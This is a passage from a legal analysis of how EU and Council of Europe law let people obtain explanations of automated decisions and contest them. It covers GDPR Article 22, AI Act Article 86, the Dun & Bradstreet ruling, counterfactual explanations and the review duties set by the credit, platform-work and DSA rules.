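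How much the output must contribute to the decision is less clear. The corresponding recital refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, but the article does not use that word. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the wider reading, which does not require the output to be the main basis, seems better. Still, an employer could cite the recital and argue that a ranking was only one of several things the recruiter considered.

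Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and this limit excludes more people than the involvement of a human reviewer does. The list covers recruitment, creditworthiness, public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance, among other uses, but not car insurance or the screening of tenants by private landlords. A listed system can also lose its high-risk status if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. Article 86 does not cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which the Act classifies as high-risk by a different route. It also expressly excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity, although Annex III lists them.

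Other law limits Article 86 in two further ways. EU law, or national law that complies with it, can create exceptions, which matters mainly for policing and border control. The article also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR's information rights will therefore often take its place where a decision is solely automated, so Article 86 adds most where a human took part in the decision.

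Article 86 may also be hard to apply when a bureau produces the score and a bank makes the decision. It covers decisions "taken by the deployer", the body that uses the system under its own authority. A bank that only buys a score arguably does not use the bureau's system in that sense, while the bureau uses the system but does not decide on the loan. A court could apply the reasoning in SCHUFA and treat the score as the bureau's decision, but the wording of Article 86 does not require it to.

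Article 86 applies only to systems that meet the AI Act's definition of AI, while Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit. The AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A European version of robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme, might well fall under this exclusion, since it could compare two sets of income figures by a fixed formula. Article 86 would then not apply to people who received false debt notices. Article 22 would still cover the notices if no human meaningfully reviewed them, because it applies to decisions based on any automated processing of personal data.

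### The thresholds in the Council of Europe's treaties

The information duties in Article 14 of the Framework Convention cover AI systems with the potential to "significantly affect human rights", and extend to decisions that such a system only "substantially informed". Article 15 requires that people have effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights under the applicable international and domestic law when a system significantly impacts their enjoyment of human rights.

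The words "substantially informed" cover many people whom "solely" excludes from Article 22, but the effect must be on human rights, not simply on the person. There is no human right to a loan, so a refused applicant would have to argue that the scoring threatened a right such as privacy or non-discrimination. That could be difficult for someone rejected because of an ordinary data error.

States have much freedom to set the treaty's thresholds. Paragraphs 101 and 102 of the Explanatory Report, which the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, let the parties decide what "significantly affect" and "substantially informed" mean. One government could treat a recruiter's use of a ranking as substantial, while another could do so only if the recruiter rarely departs from it. The Explanatory Report also states that the treaty is not meant to create new human rights, and that parties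 may take account of the particular features of policing, migration and border control. Like the AI Act, the treaty excludes simple rule-based software.

The Council of Europe treaty does not cover national defence. A party "shall not be required" to apply it to activities that protect national security interests, but may choose to, and must still respect international human rights law in those activities. The treaty does not specify who decides whether an activity serves national security, and the government that runs the system will presumably decide first. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

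Convention 108+ covers national security and defence, but lets states make exceptions by law where these are necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Its Article 9 otherwise has much the same scope as Article 22 of the GDPR. A law can authorise solely automated decisions if it contains suitable safeguards. Article 9 has no exception for contracts or consent, so a bank could not rely on either to avoid having to consider the person's views.

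Under the drafters' commentary on Convention 108+, that duty covers more than its wording suggests. A person should be able to argue that the data are wrong before the organisation uses them, or that the profile does not fit her situation. On this reading, she can intervene before the decision is made, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not guarantee, but she can influence only the decision about herself.

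### Four cases

The table shows how each of the four provisions applies to the same four people, assuming that all the texts are in force and both treaties bind the state concerned.

| Case | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Framework Convention, Article 14 | Convention 108+, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank refuses a loan because of a score it bought | Yes, if the bank draws strongly on the score | Probably, but it is unclear whether bank or bureau must explain | Only if the state applies the relevant chapters to private companies and human rights are at stake | Probably, if no human meaningfully took part |
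| Software ranks a CV low and a recruiter then rejects the candidate | No, unless the recruiter's check was a token one | Yes | Probably for a public employer; for a private one, it depends on the state's choice | No, unless the check was a token one |
| Software flags a traveller at a border and an officer refuses entry | Usually no | Yes, unless an exception in other law applies | Probably, unless the state treats the matter as national security | Usually no |
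| A public agency's chatbot gives wrong advice | No | No | Not as a decision, but perhaps as contestation of use | No |

A job candidate rejected after software ranks the CVs has the clearest right to an explanation but one of the weakest rights to contest the decision. If the recruiter read only the top-ranked CVs, the candidate can argue that the software in effect made the decision. To show this, she would need to know how the recruiter worked, which she will seldom find out without help from a court or regulator.

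The EU's directive on airline passenger records requires staff to check each automated match individually and forbids adverse decisions based on automated processing alone. The check may spare many innocent travellers a refusal. But because of it, travellers whom an officer still refuses cannot contest the decision as solely automated, and must rely on whatever appeal border law gives them.

Neither Article 22 nor Article 86 covers a chatbot's wrong advice, because advice is not a decision. Suppose an agency's chatbot gives a parent the wrong deadline for a benefit, and an official later rejects her application as late. The rejection is a decision, but a human made it, and the application really was late. Article 14 of the Framework Convention might cover the chatbot's mistake, because it mentions contesting the use of an AI system. But the parent would have to show that the chatbot could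 significantly affect human rights, and her government could conclude that it does not.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The EU has already adopted the package's delay to the AI Act, but the changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation. Article 22 currently begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, it would instead begin by stating that organisations may make such decisions if one of the conditions applies. A decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

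The Commission based its case on legal certainty. Under its draft recital, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it. Where several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive. The argument has some merit, because the contract exception would cover almost nothing if "necessary" meant that no human could make the decision. Bank employees, for example, decided on loans before software did.

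Critics saw the change as much more than a clarification. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban. The fullest criticism is in *Beyond Simplification*, a paper by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. It argues that the necessity test would become circular, because a company could design its service around automated decisions and then cite that design as proof that it needs them. EDRi also expects human review to become a formality where companies automate on a large scale, because reviewers would have little time, information or authority.

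The objection about necessity is stronger, because the change to the contract exception would have had more direct effects. Under the Commission's wording, a decision that met none of the three conditions would still have been unlawful, so the ban would have remained, although courts might have read it less strictly. EDRi probably overstates the strictness of the present necessity test when it says automation must be indispensable. The 2017 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift them. But a small lender with twenty applications a day would struggle to make that argument now, and the proposal would have made it much easier.

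The proposal kept the right to contest in paragraph 3. That right might have applied more often, since more automated decisions would have become lawful under the contract exception. But people would no longer have been able to argue that the organisation should not have automated the decision at all. The proposal would have moved Article 22 away from limiting the use of systems and towards correcting individual results.

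The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments and is separate from the Council of Europe, first dropped the amendment. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed its absence from the February compromise text. But an explanatory note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presents a new version that again amends Article 22 while keeping the prohibition and the three exceptions. Its recital restores the Commission's point about necessity, that an organisation need not show that the decision could be taken only by automated means. The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps that clarification.

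This compromise gives the critics the structure they wanted and the Commission much of the substance it wanted. Because the article does not define "necessary", a recital explaining the word could considerably influence how courts interpret it. Barczentewicz (2026), who supports reform, criticises the Council in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* for cutting changes to the law itself while expanding the recitals. In his view, this leaves more power to the regulators whose strict readings prompted the reform. His description of the package in general fits Article 22 quite well.

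Ambassadors of the member states agreed the Council's mandate on 21 October 2026, two weeks after they considered an earlier version but did not adopt it (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention Article 22, so the June draft remains the better guide to the governments' thinking on automated decisions.

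Negotiations on a final text can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, so the wording on Article 22 could change again. Until the new regulation takes effect, the 2016 text of Article 22 still applies, as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

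## The information a person needs to contest

Even someone the law clearly covers can do little with a right to contest unless she knows about the decision and has the information to challenge it. A rejected job candidate needs to find out that software ranked her application, learn why it ranked her low, and have evidence that the ranking was wrong. EU law has fairly detailed rules on notice and explanation but much less on evidence, which matters most when the organisation stands by its decision.

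### Notice that an organisation used a system

Three articles of the GDPR require an organisation to disclose solely automated decision-making. Article 13 requires disclosure at the time the organisation collects data from the person. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as payment records that a credit bureau gets from a phone company, and normally allows up to a month. Article 15 lets the person ask at any time. In all three cases, the organisation must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences for the person.

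Notices under Article 13 come before any decision, so they can only describe how the organisation decides in general. They usually appear in a privacy policy that few people read. A request under Article 15 is more useful after a refusal, because the answer can address the person's own case, and she can make the request without any grounds for suspicion. But if a recruiter made the final choice, the employer can often answer truthfully that it makes no solely automated decisions. The candidate can still ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include any score or ranking attached to her name and may be the best way to discover a system that nobody mentioned.

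Article 26(11) of the AI Act will close part of this gap when it starts to apply in December 2027. It requires deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to inform people even when the system only helps a human to decide. The corresponding recital adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The article does not specify when or how deployers must give notice, so an employer might argue that a line in the job advertisement is enough. For policing, the 2016 directive on police data applies instead, and it lets states delay or withhold the information.

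The Framework Convention sets a high standard for what the information must achieve but is vague about who must receive it. Article 14(2)(a) requires states to ensure that organisations document relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights and provide it to authorised bodies, but to the affected person only "where appropriate and applicable". Article 14(2)(b) requires the information to be sufficient for her to contest the decision and, where relevant, the use of the system. The Council of Europe explains in its commentary that she must be able to use the information in proceedings about her rights. A government could try to satisfy subparagraph (a) by having organisations inform only a regulator, but subparagraph (b) would then make little sense.

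People who aren't notified that an AI system was used mostly don't exercise their later rights. The Explanatory Report acknowledges that people may never learn that a system has affected their human rights. For example, a job candidate who receives a standard rejection email could obtain an explanation from the employer under Article 86 of the AI Act. But if she doesn't know that a system was involved, she has no reason to ask for one or to complain that she wasn't notified.

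In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC regards a failure to notify as an infringement that people can report to a market surveillance authority. It recommends that consumers first request an explanation, then complain if the answer suggests a breach. That would help people who already suspect something. For those who don't, BEUC's more useful proposal is that deployers should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, which Article 86 does not require.

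None of these provisions states that a decision is void if the organisation gave no notice. If a journalist or an inspector, for example, discovers the omission, the organisation may be fined and the person may get a late explanation, but the rejection may still stand.

### The explanation that the GDPR requires

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gives a person a right to an explanation of the decision made about her or only to a general description of the system. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in favour of a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

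The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to tell her about the logic involved in the rating. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more, and lost in October 2019. The Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand her score from what the company had told her, which included a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weight.

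That decision was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, concluded that the company had done enough to comply, although it had given CK no more information since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert said this included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

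The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information the company had sent CK showed a very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The company must explain even a complicated system, but sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

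The word "actually" was important for CK. If there were two assessments, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the one that led to the refusal and why it differed from the favourable one it had disclosed.

The judgment gives a person less help in checking whether a company's explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether the explanation must be full enough for the person to verify it. The Court of Justice replied that she can check the data through her separate right to a copy of it, but it gave her no comparable way to check the description of the method. A company that describes a method it never used will probably go undetected unless its statements contradict each other, as they did in this case.

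The Court reasoned that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), including the right to contest. CK's case went back to Vienna more than five years after the final Austrian decision, and she stood to gain an explanation there, not a phone contract.

### What Article 86 obliges a deployer to say

The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives an affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. An employer might explain that its software ranked 300 applications by how well they matched the job description, and that a recruiter read the top 50. The employer might add that the software placed this candidate 180th, mainly because it found no sign of a required licence. That explanation would probably satisfy the article, and a candidate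 who does hold the licence would know what to send.

The explanation would not have to include how often the software misses licences, or whether it misses foreign ones more often. BEUC argues that the explanation should also enable a consumer to recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight. It is hard to read that much into "the main elements of the decision taken", and a deployer that bought its system may not know how the provider tested it.

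BEUC bases its reading partly on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, in which the Court derived the content of the GDPR explanation from its purpose. BEUC argues that the same method should apply to Article 86. The AI Act's recitals offer some support, since they describe the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, includes this purpose in its summary of the right, although the words are not in the article. But the GDPR explanation serves a right to contest in Article 22(3), and the AI Act has no equivalent right for Article 86 to serve. BEUC itself asks for official guidelines and, if those fail, new legislation.

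Before the AI Act was adopted, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc published an opinion piece questioning how much Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained a right to an explanation. The Court has since confirmed that the GDPR contains this right, so Article 86 mainly adds a right to an explanation of decisions in which a human took part.

Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui write that the AI Act extends people's rights to contest, but Svetlichnaya finds no such right in it. Svetlichnaya is correct about the wording. Article 86 appears in a section headed "Remedies", but a successful request produces only an explanation. The article does not require the deployer to listen to a reply, look at the case again or give it to somebody else. A complaint under Article 85 does not give the person a right to have the deployer reconsider either.

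Hirsbrunner and colleagues use "contestation" broadly, and their case is stronger if the word includes whatever helps people to challenge AI. A candidate who learns from an Article 86 explanation that the software marked her down for a career break might use this in a sex discrimination claim. The AI Act would have helped her contest the decision under another law. But if the software overlooked her licence and a recruiter then rejected her, there may be no other law that entitles her to have the mistake corrected, even with a clear explanation of it, because private employers are largely free to choose whom they hire.

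### Why "3,000 euros more" does not reveal an error

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for her to get another result, for example that she would have been accepted with 3,000 euros more income. It is easy to understand, reveals little about the model, and resembles what the Court suggested for credit profiles.

Suppose a bank subtracts an applicant's debt from her annual income, both in thousands of euros, and lends if the result is at least 24. According to the bank's file, she earns 30,000 euros and owes 9,000. Her score is 30 − 9 = 21, so the bank refuses. With 3,000 euros more income, her score would have been 24, so the bank's statement is true. It is true in each of the following situations:

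| What is really the case | Calculation the bank should have made | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| The file and the rule are both right | 30 − 9 = 21 | Refuse |
| 7,000 euros of the debt belong to somebody else | 30 − 2 = 28 | Accept |
| The file is right, but debt should count only half as much to predict repayment well | 30 − 4.5 = 25.5 | Accept |

The applicant receives the same sentence every time. From it she learns how far she is from the bank's threshold, given the bank's data and rule. If either is wrong, the sentence is based on that mistake, and she could earn another 3,000 euros to qualify for a loan the bank should already have given her.

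The bank chooses which true counterfactual to send, and a different one would have helped her more. It could have written that it would have accepted her with a debt of 6,000 euros or less. If she owes only 2,000, she would notice at once that something was wrong.

A copy of her data would also reveal the other person's debt, so the two rights the Court distinguished in Dun & Bradstreet work reasonably well together in the second situation. They do not help in the third, because everything in the file is correct. The fault is in the rule and affects every applicant with debts.

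### What would count as evidence

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) begins by contrasting contestation with recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and changes her circumstances. Someone who contests a decision needs evidence that it was wrong.

They distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is *normatively* incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. Nobody can observe this in advance, so the bank lends only when the probability of repayment is above some threshold τ, say 90%. Let x be the applicant's true data, and p(x) the true probability that a person with such data repays. The *epistemically* correct decision is to lend if p(x) > τ. But the bank has only an estimated model p̂ and the data on file x̃, so it lends if p̂(x̃) > τ. When the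 two calculations lead to different decisions, the refusal is epistemically contestable, as in the second and third situations in the table above.

A counterfactual proves less than this. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that it would have accepted somebody almost identical to her. If the bank ought to treat the two alike, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the mistake could be the other person's acceptance. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general result and call it "somewhere contestability", meaning that there is a wrong decision somewhere close to her case. They also analyse LIME, which approximates a model around one person with a simple formula, and Anchors, which looks for a few features that almost guarantee the result. Neither of these popular tools does better, even if the person's intuitions about how the model ought to behave are right. Since most models make mistakes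 somewhere, the existence of a nearby mistake is a weak reason for reversing a particular decision.

The paper proposes three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. One is a mistake in the data, provided that the correct data would have changed the result. To find out, people need "what-if" access, which lets them enter a limited number of alternative values and see what the model returns. The applicant in the example would enter a debt of 2,000 euros and get a score of 28. This argument assumes that the model is right, which a bank can hardly dispute while using it.

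People can also bring evidence that the model did not use. If software flags a student for cheating, she might submit her drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor with more information makes, on average, no more mistakes than one with less. However, the school has no model that can process the drafts and notes, so a person has to judge them, and the student has to persuade that person.

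The third kind is called predictive multiplicity. A developer can usually train many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose 100 such models assess an applicant, and 60 refuse her while 40 accept her. Either 60 or 40 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision is correct, so a model chosen at random from this group has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. More generally, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares.

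This is probably the most original of the proposals, but it supports less than the paper suggests. The smaller of two shares can never exceed 50%, so neither can the guaranteed chance of error. Multiplicity therefore cannot show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right without a further assumption, such as that the majority of models tends to be right. Even if all 100 models refuse her, they may share a fault. The measure seems better suited to deciding which cases a human should look at again.

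Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two standards for the information a person needs to contest a decision. Information meets the *triggering* standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and the *overturn* standard if it is sufficient to reverse the decision. They define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as "a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked", and they adopt the triggering standard. This is largely why they view counterfactuals more favorably than Freiesleben and colleagues do.

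The right counterfactual can be powerful by the triggering standard. A rejected candidate who learns that she would have got an interview had she been a man, with everything else unchanged, has a strong reason to demand a review, even though this information would be useless as advice on how to succeed next time.

But she has to obtain that sentence first, and if the employer picks the counterfactual, it can pick a harmless one. A model might treat white applicants and men no differently from others and still favour white men, so somebody has to test combinations as well as single characteristics. Three characteristics the employer may not use require seven tests, and ten require 1,023.

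She may also fail to recognise a useful counterfactual. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But this man has too much iron because of thalassemia, a blood disorder. The counterfactual about his diet gives him a good argument, but only if he knows enough medicine to make it.

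They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the field. For errors in the data, they recommend simply showing people their records and asking whether these are correct. This is sensible, could happen before the decision, and would cost far less than case workers. They acknowledge the expense of case workers but don't settle how much is reasonable.

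Both papers therefore support some form of what-if access, though for different reasons. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already provides a basis for it and for their other kinds of evidence. Their argument is strong for the person's own data, and for additional evidence, since Article 22(3) lets her give her view. It is weaker for what-if access, though the Court's remark about variations in the data gives it some support. Nothing in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment suggests that a bank must train 100 models to show an applicant how much the models' outputs differ.

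The papers are conceptual, and neither tests whether people with such access win more often. Both also define contestability narrowly. Freiesleben and colleagues leave out challenges to the bank's own standards, such as where it sets the threshold, and Huang and Grote treat whether an organisation should use a model at all as a separate question of "justification". Everything the two papers propose would leave a person much better equipped to correct her own result, but little better equipped to contest the system's use.

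### Secrets, security and other people's data

Organisations have good reasons not to disclose everything. With enough queries, a competitor might reconstruct a model, and a fraudster might learn what to avoid. The expert's list in CK's case would have included other people's scores. Huang and Grote accept that privacy requires a limit on the number of queries, even though a person contesting a decision is less likely to find the error with fewer queries. They add that well-off people may be best placed to exploit what they learn about a model.

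Under the GDPR, a data protection authority or court can decide this conflict. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company which invokes a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because a state cannot fix the result of the weighing in advance.

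Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusing to explain a decision than for refusing to disclose a formula, and the Court does not consider a bare formula an adequate explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act allows exceptions set out in other law, but it does not mention trade secrets and has no procedure for weighing them. A court might well follow the GDPR approach.

The Framework Convention leaves more to governments than the GDPR does. According to the Explanatory Report, states must strike a "proper balance" between transparency and interests such as privacy, trade secrets and national security, without altering existing human rights law. They can limit the information duties in Article 14 where necessary for public order or security. The report also notes that even a system's designers often cannot trace exactly how it reached a result. Under the GDPR, the Court requires an independent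 body to examine withheld information. The treaty has no such requirement, and a government may weigh its own interest in secrecy against the rights of a person its own system has flagged.

Security is the most serious of these objections. If a benefits agency reveals that it flags claimants who change address three times in a year, fraudsters will adapt. But the agency can still show a claimant the addresses it has on file for her, which she presumably knows already, without revealing the rule. If one belongs to somebody else, she has what she needs to challenge the result.

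A faulty rule is harder to expose in this way, because the evidence is what the organisation wants to protect, such as the formula and other people's results. The authority or court that receives this material may see that the bank counts debt too heavily, but in a dispute over access it decides only how much of the material one applicant may read.

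## Human review by the body that decided

A person who finds or suspects a mistake will usually start with the organisation that made the decision. A bank, for example, can reopen a file within days and already holds most of the evidence. But it would be judging its own work, so the value of the review depends heavily on what the law requires of the reviewer.

Four EU laws regulate such reviews. Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies to solely automated decisions in general, the 2023 consumer credit directive to loans, and the 2024 Platform Work Directive to work that people find through apps, such as food delivery. The 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) applies when an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, among other measures.

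### Who may ask, and by when

The GDPR lets the person concerned ask for human intervention and sets no time limit for the request. Waiting is still unwise, because an employer that has already filled the post has little left to reconsider.

The consumer credit directive also covers decisions in which a human took part. In the final text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". If a loan officer refuses an applicant after looking at a score, the applicant can therefore ask for a review, even though Article 22 may not help her.

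The European Union's Platform Work Directive is similarly broad. Its Article 11 covers decisions "taken or supported by an automated decision-making system", and it protects self-employed people as well as employees. A representative can request a review on a worker's behalf where national law or practice allows it. However, the article excludes business users as defined in a 2019 regulation on online platforms. These are people who offer goods or services to consumers through a platform in a commercial or professional capacity, which could well include a self-employed plumber who finds customers through an app. The 2019 regulation gives business users their own complaint procedure but sets no fixed deadline for the answer.

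Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months after learning of a decision to complain about it free of charge. Small platforms don't have to offer this procedure. People who reported a post can also use it if the platform refuses to remove the post. None of the other three laws lets people contest a decision to leave things as they are.

### Who reviews, and what they look at

Article 22(3) mentions only "human intervention". Under the data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the person affected has sent. The same authority and capability are needed for anyone's involvement in a decision to count as meaningful. As good practice, the guidelines suggest that the message announcing the decision include a link to an appeals process, with agreed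 timescales and a named contact. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the GDPR, so an organisation that ignores them takes a risk.

The guidelines do not specify what would make a decision wrong. Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, asks on what grounds a person can contest a decision if the algorithm followed its programming. A reviewer who checks only whether it did will find nothing to correct in such a decision.

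Lyons and colleagues also ask whether the reviewer may rely on the information that the algorithm used. If she starts from the same file and the same score, she may repeat the mistake. Starting afresh takes more work, and she may then judge this applicant by a different standard from everyone else. Few of the Australian submissions they analysed considered whether review procedures designed to catch human errors would suit algorithmic ones. In the earlier example of the bank whose rule counted debt too heavily, every figure in the applicant's file was right, so a conscientious employee who checked the figures would confirm the refusal.

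The consumer credit directive gives a reviewer more standards to apply, because it regulates the assessment itself. Lenders must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and verify it. They may not use health data or information from social networks, and they may not rely only on a person's credit history. They must also document their procedures and the information they used. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, these are substantive grounds, which Article 22 of the GDPR lacks. An applicant who discovers that the lender looked at her social media profile can argue that the assessment was unlawful, without having to show that it was unfair.

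Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive is headed "Human review", but its paragraph on reviews does not use the word "human" and only requires "the digital labour platform" to review the decision. A court would probably read the heading and the paragraph together. The article also gives workers access to a contact person to discuss and clarify the facts and reasons behind a decision. This person must have the competence, training and authority to do that, but the text does not mention a power to reverse decisions. The directive does require such a power for the staff who oversee the platform's automated systems in general, and it protects them from dismissal and discipline for using it. It would be sensible for a platform to give both jobs to the same people, but it is not obliged to.

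A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, so a review is the second time a human considers the case. For other decisions, such as who gets which shift, the review may be the first time a human is involved.

The DSA leaves the most room for software. Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A platform can therefore let software sort complaints and propose answers, as long as staff have some part in the outcome. A stricter rule might be unworkable given how much content the largest platforms moderate, but this one brings back the problem of token human involvement, which already makes Article 22 hard to apply.

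None of the four laws requires the reviewer to be a different person from whoever made or approved the first decision.

### What a review can change

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the consumer credit directive would have given people the right to obtain human intervention "to review the decision" and the right to "contest" both the assessment and the decision. In the final text, human intervention consists of the rights to get an explanation, to express a view, and to "request a review". A lender could argue that this wording does not oblige it to carry out the review.

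This reading is not very convincing. The consumer has a right to "request and obtain" human intervention, and the review is part of that intervention. The next paragraph of the article also requires lenders to inform rejected applicants of their right to "human assessment" and of "the procedure for contesting the decision". The verb that the legislature removed from one paragraph still appears in the next, so consumers probably lose less from the change than it first appears.

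A less conspicuous change may matter more. The proposal allowed a lender to grant credit exceptionally, despite a negative assessment, in "specific and well justified circumstances". The final text drops this exception and allows credit only where the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet her obligations. A reviewer who accepts a negative assessment therefore cannot approve the loan, even if he thinks the applicant deserves a chance. The reviewer would first have to find a fault in the assessment or repeat it with new information. This serves the rule's purpose of protecting people from debts they can't repay, but it also leaves the reviewer less discretion than the phrase "human intervention" suggests. Even a favourable new assessment does not oblige the lender to grant the loan.

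Under the DSA, a platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think that the post was neither illegal nor contrary to the platform's terms. The platform judges the complaint by its own rules, so a user can argue that the software misapplied a ban on nudity to a photograph of a statue, but cannot use this procedure to argue that the ban is too broad.

The Platform Work Directive goes furthest. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it, or offer adequate compensation where rectification is impossible. "In any event", it must also take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, including, if appropriate, changing the automated system or ceasing to use it. If a delivery app cut a courier's pay because a faulty location signal placed her outside her zone, the platform would have to pay her what it owes and also deal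 with the fault, which presumably affects other couriers too.

On the three tests for a corrective provision, Article 11 applies after the event and starts from a single decision, but its outcome can extend to the system, which is more than the other three laws require of a review. However, the duty depends on an infringement of the worker's rights, so a merely foolish decision may not trigger it. The platform is also the first to judge what is "appropriate", and it might decide that an instruction to staff is enough. The article does not require the platform to tell the courier what it changed, if anything.

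### When the answer is due

An organisation that receives a request under Article 22 of the GDPR has one month to tell the person what action it has taken. It can add two months if the request is complex or it has received many requests. A bank might argue that a letter saying a review has started meets the first deadline, but a regulator is unlikely to accept this if nothing follows.

The consumer credit directive sets no deadline for the review. A member state can probably set one, because the directive forbids diverging national rules only on matters it harmonises. The DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely manner but does not specify a number of days.

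The Platform Work Directive sets two deadlines that fit together poorly because they run from different dates. The platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving a request for review, but it must rectify an infringing decision within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform should have corrected it by 15 March, nine days before its reply is due.

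One could solve this by reading "the decision" as the outcome of the review, but the same paragraph uses the word for the original decision. The literal reading is not absurd, since it gives platforms a reason to look for their own mistakes before anyone complains. Either way, a courier who asks late does not seem to lose her claim, because the platform must still act "without delay". National laws could usefully clarify the point.

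The table compares the four laws with the Council of Europe's 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems.

| | GDPR, Article 22(3) | Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | DSA, Article 20 | Council of Europe recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Solely automated, under a contract or consent | Credit decisions that involve automated processing | Any that an automated system took or supported | Removals, suspensions and refusals to act on a report | Relevant decisions of algorithmic systems |
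| Who may ask | The person concerned | The consumer | The worker or a representative | The user, or whoever reported the content | Affected individuals and groups |
| Time to ask | No limit | No limit | No limit | At least six months | No limit |
| Reviewer | A human with power to change the result (guidelines) | A human at the lender | The platform, under the heading "Human review" | Qualified staff supervise; software may assist | Not specified |
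| What the review covers | All relevant data, including new information (guidelines) | The assessment and the decision | Not specified, but the reply must be substantiated | Whether the content breaks the law or the platform's terms | A "thorough review" |
| Possible result | A new decision | A new assessment and decision, not necessarily a loan | Correction or compensation, and steps against repetition | Reversal | A non-automated decision |
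| Answer due | One month, or three in complex cases | No deadline | Two weeks | "Timely" | No deadline |

### Whether the two directives apply yet

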